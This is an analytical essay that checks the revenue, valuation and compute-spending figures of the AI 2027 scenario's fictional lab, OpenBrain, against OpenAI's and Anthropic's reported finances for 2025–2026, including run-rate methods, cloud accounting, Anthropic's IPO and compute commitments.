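Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic grew so fast because AI coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of its Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. If so, revenue growth could slow once coding customers have caught up with what the agents can do, much as OpenAI's did after the launch of ChatGPT, unless better models open up other kinds of office work. Dean also expected agents to drive sales, but in his figures the big jump in revenue per chip comes in 2027. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, already had a run rate above $2.5 billion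 in February 2026. That was nearly a fifth of the company's total at the time.

The filing is also relevant to the objection that large corporate contracts take longer to sign than a lab's technical lead lasts. Rijo reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September 2026, meaning that customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. A customer that pays by usage can spend many times more without negotiating again, and much of Anthropic's growth seems to have come that way.

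### How each company calculates its run rate

Anthropic scales its recent sales up to a yearly figure, according to a person familiar with the matter whom Reuters Breakingviews cited and Willison (2026) quoted in a post of 31 May. It multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, to cover 364 days, and adds one month of subscription sales multiplied by 12.

OpenAI also adds subscriptions and usage together to calculate annualised revenue. Landymore describes the usage figure as a yearly projection based on customers' recent data, which leaves somewhat more room for judgement than a fixed multiplier. However, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites The Information's finding that the two companies annualise recent sales in roughly similar ways.

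Both methods are sensitive to a busy month, because a temporary surge in usage is multiplied by thirteen and customers may not keep using the company's models at that rate. Multiplying a quarter's booked revenue by four is steadier, but it reflects the middle of the quarter rather than the end. For the third quarter of 2026, it gives $40 billion for OpenAI and $68 billion for Anthropic, compared with reported run rates of $50 billion and $71 billion. The gap is much larger for OpenAI because its revenue grew faster during the quarter.

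The filing shows that Anthropic's published run rates did not overstate its revenue for January to September 2026. Steady growth between those run rates would imply revenue of about $31.5 billion for the period, and the company booked $33.2 billion. Several of the run rates were announced as "over" a round number, which would account for some of the difference.

### Sales through cloud partners

OpenAI and Anthropic record sales through cloud providers differently, which affects the comparison between them more than the formula does. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a model through a cloud provider, which keeps part of the money. A lab that books the sale gross records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while a lab that books it net records only what it receives. Anthropic books these sales gross and, according to Futurum Group, lists the provider's cut under sales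 and marketing. OpenAI books some partner sales net, including those through Microsoft.

Both methods comply with American accounting rules. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that the choice depends on which company is the principal in the sale, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal. Two companies with the same business model can reach opposite conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the regulator.

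In September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion. OpenAI had prepared the higher figure for investors who wanted to see its sales calculated by Anthropic's method. A comparison using the $70 billion figure would have put OpenAI more than five months ahead of OpenBrain, when on its usual accounting it was two months ahead.

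Converting Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's method has a much smaller effect. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net booking would lower the company's revenue by 6 to 10 per cent. That would have reduced the end-of-September figure from $71 billion to between $64 billion and $67 billion.

The same change of method moves OpenAI's revenue by $20 billion and Anthropic's by at most $7 billion. The effect depends on the share of a lab's sales that go through partners, multiplied by the share of those sales that the partners keep. For Anthropic, this comes to 6 to 10 per cent of what customers pay. For OpenAI, it would be 29 per cent, or $20 billion out of $70 billion. That is plausible if Microsoft keeps most of what it earns from selling OpenAI's models. For example, if partners kept 80 per cent, $25 billion of partner sales would explain the full $20 billion.

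Under their agreement, OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its sales, which press reports in 2025 put at 20 per cent. OpenAI's reported revenue and the OpenAI revenue from which Dean started both appear to be figures before that payment, so subtracting it only from the reported revenue would make the comparison unfair. Doing so would reduce OpenAI's November run rate to $40 billion and put it about two and a half months behind the scenario.

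The table below applies each convention to both companies in the third quarter of 2026. The leads are rounded to the nearest half month.

| Convention | OpenAI | OpenAI's lead over OpenBrain | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead over OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run rate on 30 September, each company's own method | $50B | 2 months | $71B | 5½ months |
| Run rate on 30 September, both net | $50B | 2 months | $64B–$67B | 4½–5 months |
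| Run rate on 30 September, both gross | about $70B | 5½ months | $71B | 5½ months |
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 (mid-August) | $40B | 1 month | $68B | 6½ months |

Net booking is the fairest basis for judging the scenario because Dean based OpenBrain's revenue on OpenAI's. On that basis, Anthropic would have passed $55 billion two to four weeks later, in the first half of July. Its likely revenue for 2026 would fall from about $53 billion to between $48 billion and $50 billion, still more than Dean's $45 billion.

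The ranking of the two labs is much less certain than the leader's lead over the scenario. At the end of September, Anthropic was about 30 per cent larger than OpenAI if both companies' revenue is booked net, but the two were practically equal if it is booked gross. Axios had argued earlier that month that accounting could not explain the gap between them, but it considered only how much net booking would reduce Anthropic's figure. Under either convention, the larger company's run rate is between four and a half and six and a half months ahead of OpenBrain's.

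### What the filing corrected

Anthropic's filing mainly corrected the impression that run rates had given of its 2025 revenue. Anthropic ended the year with a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was just under $4.6 billion. Comparing the run rate with Dean's figure of $14 billion for OpenBrain's 2025 revenue would have put Anthropic at nearly two-thirds of OpenBrain's level, when it was at about a third.

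Anthropic's leaked quarterly figures were accurate. The company had projected $10.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026, according to Augment. In August, Fortune (2026) reported a preliminary figure of more than $11.5 billion from company documents, and the filing gave $11.56 billion. For the third quarter, Mowshowitz cited $16.8 billion a few days before the amended filing gave $16.96 billion. This makes OpenAI's figures slightly more credible, since they reach the public in much the same way, but no filing has confirmed them yet.

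### Projections for 2027

OpenAI's expectations for 2027 revenue have ranged from a run rate of $44 billion, which it passed in September 2026, to the $100 billion Altman hinted at. The company also projects more than $280 billion for 2030. If it books about $35 billion in 2026, growing at a constant rate to $280 billion in 2030 would give it about $59 billion in 2027, or about 42% of the scenario's $140 billion.

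That is probably too low for 2027. FutureSearch's November forecast puts OpenAI's run rate at $95 billion by mid-2027. But FutureSearch had already seen the strong third quarter when OpenAI fell short that month, and the shortfall suggests caution about any forecast that extends the summer's growth. To book $140 billion in 2027 from a run rate of $50 billion in January, OpenAI would have to grow steadily to a run rate of about $300 billion by December, a sixfold increase.

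Anthropic's prospectus is of little help here because companies selling shares in the United States seldom include revenue forecasts. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that the company does warn investors its growth may slow sharply. Such warnings are standard in a prospectus, but Anthropic's third quarter shows that the risk is real.

Even if its run rate stopped growing after October 2026, Anthropic would book $81 billion in 2027. To reach Dean's $140 billion, it would need to add about $7.4 billion to its run rate every month from November 2026 to the end of 2027. It added $10 billion in October, but about $3 billion a month in August and September. At the average pace of those three months, it would book about $124 billion in 2027, more than the $106 billion implied by the scenario's run rates but less than Dean's figure.

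## Valuations in the scenario and in the market

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain is worth $500 billion in June 2025, $1 trillion around the turn of the year and $2.5 trillion in 2026. OpenAI was worth $500 billion at the end of 2025, half as much as OpenBrain, although its run rate was slightly higher. Anthropic, which has since overtaken OpenAI in revenue, was worth about $2.3 trillion on 4 December 2026 by the broadest count of its shares. Ten days earlier, it was worth less than $1.5 trillion by the same count.

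AI Futures Project gives only the year 2026 for the $2.5 trillion valuation and pairs it with the $55 billion run rate. The comparisons below assume that both figures are for the end of December, which is the most lenient reading.

### Completed deals

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. It reached $500 billion that October through a sale of existing shares, four months later than OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI company, reached the same value. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later scored valuation growth at 44 per cent of the scenario's pace.

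In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank at a pre-money valuation (the company's value before the new cash) of $730 billion. The round had grown to $122 billion by March, which brought the valuation to $852 billion. The new cash therefore accounted for about a third of the increase since October.

Anthropic's valuation was $380 billion in its February 2026 funding round. By July it was $965 billion, according to *OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), a note for the research firm PitchBook.

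Anthropic then became the first of the two to list on the stock market. It priced its initial public offering (IPO) on 18 November at $83 a share, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reported that Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public, and that seven partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. The public sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Joins Direxion’s Trillions ETF* (2026) gives a final total of about $119.5 billion, which matches the public sale plus the partners' purchase if the banks also used their option to sell 15 per cent more shares.

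The table divides each valuation by the run rate nearest to it in time. OpenAI's run rate for October 2025 is an interpolation.

| Date | Company | Valuation | How investors set it | Run rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | $300B | Funding round | $8B | 38 |
| *June 2025* | *OpenBrain* | *$500B* | – | *$10.4B* | *48* |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $500B | Share sale | about $15B | 33 |
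| *End of 2025* | *OpenBrain* | *$1T* | – | *$18B* | *56* |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $380B | Funding round | $14B | 27 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $852B | Funding round | $25B | 34 |
| By July 2026 | Anthropic | $965B | Private valuation | $47B (May) | 21 |
| 6 November 2026 | OpenAI | $1.25T | Funding round, partly complete | $50B | 25 |
| 18 November 2026 | Anthropic | $1.5T | IPO price | $81B (October) | 19 |
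| 4 December 2026 | Anthropic | about $2.3T | Stock market | $81B (October) | 28 |
| *End of 2026* | *OpenBrain* | *$2.5T* | – | *$55B* | *45* |

Anthropic's December valuation depends on how many shares are counted. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives a market capitalisation of $1.58 trillion on 3 December, when the shares closed at $121.04, which implies about 13 billion shares. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gives nearly $2.2 trillion for the same day, with the shares at about $122, which implies about 18 billion shares.

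The larger count presumably includes shares not yet issued, such as those employees can claim through stock options. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) calls the $1.5 trillion IPO valuation "fully diluted", which means that it counts such shares. Private funding rounds normally use the fully diluted count too, so it is the fairer basis for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, and with OpenBrain, whose valuation in the scenario starts from OpenAI's private valuation. On the smaller count, Anthropic was worth about $1.65 trillion on 4 December, or two-thirds of the scenario's figure for 2026.

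### Talks and listing plans

Several of the valuations cited in 2026 were targets that no investor had paid. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public on 8 June and had been preparing to list as early as September, with a working target of $1 trillion. Later in June, its advisers reportedly offered it a choice between listing in 2026 at a lower valuation and waiting until 2027 to try for the full $1 trillion. Rolfes reports that Altman refused to go below that figure. Shares in SpaceX, which had listed earlier that month, had just fallen about a third from their peak, and this seems to have settled an eight-month argument inside OpenAI.

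Rolfes took the delay as evidence that OpenAI could not have sold its shares at $1 trillion in the summer. He calculated that at Anthropic's ratio of 20.5, OpenAI would need a run rate of about $49 billion to be worth that much. He allowed 12 to 18 months for this, but it took less than three months.

OpenAI went back to private investors instead. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* described early talks about a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, and *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company first sought $1.4 trillion. The final valuation was $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that investors wired $11 billion on 6 November and that up to $9 billion more could follow. *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (24/7 Wall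 St., 2026) cites a social media post about a CNBC report that the total was $15 billion by 12 November. OpenAI may still raise the remaining $5 billion and now plans to list in 2027, but neither is certain.

### How revenue can keep up while valuation lags

A valuation equals the run rate multiplied by the ratio between the two, so a company can match OpenBrain's revenue and still be worth much less. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's run rate was 1.11 times OpenBrain's (20/18) and its ratio was 0.45 times OpenBrain's (25/56). Multiplying the two gives

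1.11 × 0.45 ≈ 0.50,

which is OpenAI's $500 billion over OpenBrain's $1 trillion. Anthropic's IPO is a more extreme case. Its run rate was already 1.47 times OpenBrain's figure for the end of 2026, but its ratio was only 0.41 times as high, so its valuation came to 60 per cent of $2.5 trillion.

The scenario assumed from the start that investors would pay more for each dollar of sales than they were paying for OpenAI. OpenAI's valuation was about 38 times its sales in April 2025, while OpenBrain's had to be about 56 times its sales to reach $1 trillion on $18 billion. At a ratio of 38, OpenBrain would have been worth about $680 billion at the end of 2025 and $2.1 trillion at the end of 2026. OpenAI's actual ratio fell to 25 by the end of 2025 because its sales grew and no new valuation was set. The ratio rose to 34 with the March funding round and was back at 25 in November.

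At a ratio of 25, a company needs a revenue run rate of $100 billion to be worth $2.5 trillion. OpenBrain reaches that run rate in mid-2027. If a real company followed the scenario's revenue path and investors priced it as they price OpenAI, it would therefore reach the scenario's 2026 valuation about six months late.

Competition may be one reason for the lower ratios. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but when AI Futures Project graded the scenario, it found that the real lead among the top American labs was between zero and two months. Investors pay for future profits, and a company whose rivals can match its product within weeks will find it harder to charge much more than its costs. OpenAI's losses are consistent with this. Rolfes cites leaked accounts showing an operating loss of nearly $21 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, and company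 projections of $63 billion in cash losses from operations in 2027.

Some other companies in the industry have high ratios of valuation to revenue. Rolfes lists xAI, now part of SpaceX, at $250 billion on a run rate of $3.2 billion, a ratio of 78. Safe Superintelligence, a research start-up, had a valuation of $32 billion and no revenue. Investors seem to pay such ratios mostly for companies with small sales and large ambitions. The scenario uses a similar ratio for a company with one of the fastest-growing large businesses in history. This is possible if investors expect sales to triple again, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reached a ratio that high in any of these deals.

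In July, the ratio of valuation to revenue was 34.1 for OpenAI and 20.5 for Anthropic. Rolfes attributed most of the difference to Anthropic's practice of booking cloud sales gross. He reduced Anthropic's revenue by 30 per cent to put it on OpenAI's accounting basis, which raises Anthropic's ratio to about 29. But the person familiar with Anthropic's finances who spoke to Axios put the reduction at only 6 to 10 per cent, which would raise the ratio to 22 or 23 and leave more than four-fifths of the gap unexplained.

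### What a valuation measures

Revenue comes from thousands or millions of customers, but a private valuation can rest on a few investors buying a small stake. OpenAI received $11 billion on 6 November for about 0.9 per cent of the company.

A headline valuation can also overstate what ordinary shares are worth, because private investors usually buy preferred shares. If the company is later sold for a low price, preferred shareholders get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for 1 per cent of a company on those terms, and someone buys the company two years later for $20 billion. The investor can take back the whole $1 billion, while an ordinary shareholder with 1 per cent gets less than $200 million. Part of the investor's $1 billion paid for that protection, but the headline valuation of $100 billion is calculated as if every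 share had it.

Some investors have other reasons to buy. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's spring round and Amazon put in $50 billion. The same announcement included a partnership with Amazon and a supply of computing power from Nvidia. A supplier can accept a high share price if the company will spend much of the money on the supplier's products. Rolfes calls private valuations "administered prices" because a private company does not have to find buyers for a large part of itself at the stated price.

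Private valuations also go out of date. When Anthropic announced on 6 April that its run rate had passed $30 billion, it had more revenue than OpenAI, but its $380 billion valuation from February was less than half of OpenAI's $852 billion. Dividing Anthropic's February valuation by its April run rate gives a ratio of 13. The ratio is low mostly because Anthropic's sales had doubled in the previous eight weeks without a new funding round to update its valuation.

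A stock-market listing keeps a company's valuation up to date, but the valuation can then swing from day to day. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34 per cent above the IPO price, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The shares fell the next day and were still closing below $83 on 25 November. By 3 December they had risen for six sessions in a row and gained nearly 50 per cent from their lowest close. They rose another 4.1 per cent on 4 December, to about $126.

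Assuming OpenBrain's valuation grows steadily from $1 trillion to $2.5 trillion over 2026, Anthropic's valuation was nearly six months behind the scenario at its lowest close in late November and within two weeks of it on 4 December. Anthropic's revenue cannot have changed nearly as much in those seven trading days. OpenAI's valuation in its November round was about seven months behind the same path.

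Even Anthropic's market price comes from trading in a small part of the company. The shares sold to the public, including the extra 15 per cent, are about 6 per cent of the fully diluted total. Some of the demand for them also has little to do with Anthropic's prospects. Nasdaq announced on 3 December that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on its exchange, on 21 December, and funds that track the index will have to buy the shares at any price.

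Investors who know the company well can also disagree widely about its value. Before the IPO, according to Deutscher, several of Anthropic's shareholders reportedly thought $1.5 trillion was unrealistic, and one suggested something closer to $1 trillion. Revenue is a better guide than valuation to whether AI is as useful as the scenario predicted. A valuation better reflects investors' expectations, which in 2025 were evidently lower than those in AI 2027.

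### The autumn fall in AI shares

The scenario also has the American stock market rising by 30 per cent in 2026. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, ended 2025 at roughly 6,850, so a 30 per cent rise would take it to about 8,900. It closed at 7,297 on 4 December 2026, up between 6 and 7 per cent for the year. To reach 8,900 by the end of the year, it would have to gain another 22 per cent in less than four weeks.

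The index had come somewhat closer to the scenario in October, when it set a record. By 20 November, a sell-off led by technology shares had taken it more than 10 per cent below that record, according to AP's *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026). This implies an October peak of around 7,700, about 12 per cent above the level at the start of the year. The scenario was therefore well ahead of the market even before the fall. Prices rose 5.6 per cent in the last full week of November, the best week since April 2025.

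AI shares fell again on 4 December after reports that OpenAI's run rate had not grown in two months. Technology shares in the S&P 500 lost more than 3.8 per cent that day, and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Oracle has a $300 billion data-centre contract with OpenAI. Oracle's shares dropped 9.5 per cent, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 12.2 per cent, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks*.

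Investors had other worries as well. Nvidia's 7.8 per cent fall followed a report that it would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts, and its chief executive had just faced questions in the Senate about chips diverted to China. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was above 5 per cent, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week. Higher rates reduce what investors will pay for profits that are years away, and those profits make up most of an AI company's value. AI shares can therefore fall even if the technology keeps improving at the same pace.

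Luke Lango, a technology analyst, told Kiplinger that demand was probably moving from OpenAI to other companies rather than collapsing, since Anthropic was still growing. Anthropic's shares rose that day, while shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell. OpenAI has no listed shares, so its valuation stayed at the $1.25 trillion investors had agreed to a month earlier, before they knew its sales had stalled.

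## What the leading lab spends on compute

OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025, which is what Dean had forecast for OpenBrain. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026, compared with $40 billion for OpenBrain in the scenario. Anthropic has had higher sales than OpenAI since the spring of 2026 but spends much less on compute. The scenario was furthest off on training. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than a fortieth of the computation that OpenBrain uses for Agent-1.

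### How Dean gets from chips to dollars

Dean first estimates how much computing power the leading lab will have, then what it will cost. The world's stock of AI chips grows 2.25 times a year in his forecast, and the leading lab's share of it grows 1.5 times a year, from about 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20 per cent at the end of 2027. The lab's computing power therefore grows by

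2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4 times a year,

or about 40 times in three years.

Spending grows more slowly because chips get cheaper for the work they do. Nvidia's B200 costs about 1.3 times as much as an H100 and is 2.5 times as fast, so a dollar buys 1.9 times as much computation. The two chips came out about 20 months apart, which makes the improvement roughly 1.5 times a year. Dean lowers this to an average of 1.4 because he expects competition for chips to push prices up in 2027. Spending then grows by

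3.4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.4 times a year.

(Dean's text gives the divisor as 1.5 at this step, but his answer of 2.4 requires 1.4.)

His yearly figures grow somewhat faster than 2.4 times a year. He rounds the $5.4 billion that OpenAI expected to spend in 2024 up to $6 billion, then multiplies by about 2.7 for 2025 and by 2.5 for each of the next two years, which gives $16 billion, $40 billion and $100 billion. At a steady 2.4 times a year from $5.4 billion, OpenBrain would spend only about $75 billion in 2027.

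Dean's breakdown of how OpenBrain uses its chips has different totals. Dividing each set of totals by the average number of chips in use shows the prices it is based on.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chips in use (H100e) | 250,000 | 1M | 4M | 10.75M |
| Compute cost, financial projections | $6B | $16B | $40B | $100B |
| Cost per H100e for the year | $24,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 | $9,300 |
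| Compute cost, chip-use breakdown | $5.4B | $12.5B | $30B | $120B |
| Cost per H100e for the year | $21,600 | $12,500 | $7,500 | $11,200 |

In the financial projections, the cost of running a chip falls every year and levels off in 2027, much as Dean describes. In the breakdown, it falls by about 40 per cent a year and then rises by half, although he expects price-performance to keep improving slowly in 2027. He calls the breakdown "a best guess not an informed forecast", and the scenario's side panel uses the $40 billion figure for 2026. The financial projections are therefore the better test of his forecasting.

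### Hardware costs that are not yearly spending

The side panel's $200 billion for 2026 is the cost of all the hardware OpenBrain is using, and it is consistent with the $40 billion that Dean gives as the company's compute cost for the year. The $100 billion for OpenBrain's data-centre network in late 2025, which draws 2 gigawatts, is also a total hardware cost. If the hardware in use grows from $100 billion to $200 billion during 2026, it averages about $150 billion. Spread over the four years Dean expects chips to last, that is $37.5 billion a year, close to his $40 billion.

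OpenAI's yearly spending is higher than OpenBrain's, but comparing its planned $50 billion with the $200 billion would make it appear to be only a quarter as much.

Dean also estimates that the leading lab, OpenBrain, will spend about $90 billion on building its own data centres in late 2026 and 2027. He expects these to hold around 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Since OpenBrain uses up to 20 per cent, it would still rent most of its chips.

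### What OpenAI and Anthropic spend

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the best single source on the labs' hardware, cites media reports for OpenAI's $16 billion in 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave the $50 billion figure for 2026 in testimony. It was a plan, made before OpenAI had incurred most of the year's costs, but the company's later accounts are consistent with it. Revenue plus adjusted operating losses for the first nine months imply total costs of about $50 billion, including salaries and other non-compute expenses, and those costs were rising each quarter.

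*'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus put its 2025 compute and infrastructure costs at $7.33 billion, three times the 2024 figure. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic's compute spending would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. If spending then stayed at $6 billion a quarter, the 2026 total would be $21 billion. That is probably too low, because Rijo's report on the third quarter links the company's loss to $5 billion of short-term compute. If that $5 billion came on top of the $6 billion, and the fourth quarter was similar, the total would be $31 billion.

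| Measure | OpenBrain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cost, 2025 | $16B | $16B | $7.3B |
| Compute cost, 2026 | $40B | $50B (plan) | $21B–$31B (estimate) |
| Power, end of 2025 | 2 GW | 1.9 GW | 1.4 GW |
| Power, end of 2026 | 6 GW | 5–6 GW (forecast) | 5–6 GW (forecast) |
| Chips, around the end of 2025 | 1.6M H100e | 1.7M H100e | at least 1M H100e |
| Share of the world's chips | 9% | 8.5% | at least 5% |

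OpenBrain's chip count and share are Dean's averages for July 2025 to February 2026, when OpenBrain trains Agent-1. Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's chip count from the power capacity OpenAI disclosed, assuming this covered only the computing equipment. If it also covered cooling and the rest of the building, the count could be up to 30 per cent lower. Including the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models would raise the count by about 25 per cent. Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts deserves some caution because it is a rival's estimate, taken from an internal OpenAI memo.

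Epoch AI itself puts OpenAI's share of world computing power higher, at 10 to 15 per cent, because it leaves out chips that companies have bought but not yet installed. It estimates that 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, out of about 20 million sold. Dean counts chips once they are produced, so the fairer comparison uses all 20 million.

OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 was thus very close to OpenBrain's, though it got there differently. OpenAI's computing power had roughly quadrupled each year, faster than the 3.4-fold growth Dean forecast. The world's supply tripled in 2025, well above his forecast of 2.25 times. OpenAI's share of that supply grew by 33% to 40%, somewhat less than the 50% he forecast, so his two errors partly cancelled.

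OpenAI's 2026 budget is $10 billion larger than OpenBrain's, but it may not buy more computing power. Dean assumed prices would keep falling, but Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100e and part of a second one, and Epoch AI suspects the price includes a large premium. Outside forecasts from the spring put each lab at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, about the same as OpenBrain. For 2027, OpenAI expects capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, and Dean projects around 10 for OpenBrain.

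### Commitments that run for years

In November 2025, OpenAI said it had committed to $1.4 trillion of computing deals over eight years, according to *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025). That averages $175 billion a year, eleven times what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025. Most of the money is not due for years, so comparing the $1.4 trillion with OpenBrain's $16 billion would wrongly suggest that the scenario's figure is far too low.

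By February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation raised the target to $856 billion. These targets give a rough idea of OpenAI's plans for 2027. If the company spends $50 billion in 2026 and raises spending by the same percentage each year, it would need annual growth of about 45 per cent to reach a five-year total of $600 billion, or about 65 per cent to reach $856 billion. It would then spend between $73 billion and $82 billion in 2027. Dean has OpenBrain spending $100 billion that year, so OpenAI would fall behind the scenario unless it spent more of the total in the early years.

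*烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's purchase commitments to cloud companies stood at an estimated $665 billion at the end of 2025, running through 2030. Most of this does not appear on OpenAI's balance sheet. *An Eye on OpenAI*, a June research note (Rolfes, 2026), gives the same figure as the cash OpenAI will burn by 2030. The note probably confuses purchase commitments with cash burn, since the July presentation put projected burn at $278 billion. Customers' payments cover part of a compute bill, so the bill can be much larger than the burn.

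Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, including about $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon. For about 80 per cent of the total, it either cannot cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. According to the draft prospectus that Dina's article describes, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." OpenBrain has no comparable obligations in the scenario. A lab with such commitments that misses its sales forecast may be unable to cut its compute spending as quickly as Dean's year-by-year figures suggest.

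### Who pays

In Dean's figures, OpenBrain's revenue overtakes its compute cost in 2026, at $45 billion against $40 billion. The side panel puts that year's revenue at only $35 billion, so the crossover that the scenario appears to forecast depends on which revenue figure is right.

| Company and period | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, 2025 | $14B | $16B | $0.88 |
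| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1B | $16B | $0.82 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6B | $7.3B | $0.63 |
| OpenBrain, 2026 (Dean's revenue) | $45B | $40B | $1.13 |
| OpenBrain, 2026 (side panel) | $35B | $40B | $0.88 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | about $35B | $50B (plan) | $0.70 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3B | about $9B | $1.80 |

OpenAI's ratio of revenue to compute spending started near OpenBrain's, but it fell while OpenBrain's rose, because OpenAI's spending grew faster than its sales. Anthropic's revenue overtook its compute spending. Even without the 6 to 10 per cent of revenue that cloud partners keep, Anthropic would have more than $1.60 for each dollar it spends on compute. One reason may be that sales grew faster than Anthropic could add chips, as its revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter. Rolfes also estimates that Anthropic's mix of chip suppliers makes its models three to four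 times cheaper to run at scale.

A lab can earn more than it spends on compute and still lose a lot of money. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports, from OpenAI's audited accounts, that the company spent about $34 billion in 2025. Compute was a little under half of that. At Anthropic, it was 58 per cent of operating expenses. If compute made up a similar share of OpenBrain's costs, its $40 billion of compute in 2026 would imply total costs of roughly $70 billion to $85 billion. Even with Dean's higher revenue figure, OpenBrain would lose at least $24 billion that year, which investors would have to cover.

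Investors covered such a gap at OpenAI. Its operating loss was $21 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The $38.5 billion net loss that Zitron reported is larger because it includes non-operating items.

OpenAI lost $9.3 billion from operations in the first quarter of 2026, or about $7 billion excluding more than $2.3 billion of share awards to staff. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives losses of $10.1 billion for the second quarter and $10.9 billion for the third. These figures seem to exclude share awards too, since Dina calls the third-quarter loss adjusted. On that basis, OpenAI lost about $28 billion in nine months. Although the loss grew in dollars between the second and third quarters, it fell from 151 per cent of revenue to 109 per cent.

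Cash burn is a separate measure because share awards use no cash and equipment purchases can use cash long before they appear as an expense. OpenAI's forecasts of its 2026 burn have been poor. In November 2025, it expected to burn 57 per cent of its revenue, and in February 2026, $25 billion. By December it expected to burn $45 billion, according to a report from The Information relayed in Pritchard's *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026* (2026). That would be nearly 130 per cent of revenue. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so it would have to burn an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three to reach that total.

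Anthropic's operating loss, by contrast, fell from $8.06 billion in 2025 to $693 million in the first half of 2026, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Its net loss for those six months was $80.7 billion, but this is a poor measure of its spending because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

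### Whether labs would have to cut research

The essayist who disputed the scenario's revenue in April 2025 also doubted that anyone would keep paying for the research. The essayist argued that investors ultimately want profit and accept losses at software companies because serving an extra customer costs almost nothing, whereas every answer from an AI lab uses computing power. The essayist estimated that OpenAI would need a research budget of $183 billion in 2028, more than all the venture capital that went into business software worldwide in 2024. OpenAI had just raised money from SoftBank, which spent unusually freely and was running out of cash, and the essayist thought OpenAI could never raise as much again. The essayist concluded that OpenAI would have to cut research sharply in 2027, when the scenario has OpenBrain spending more than ever.

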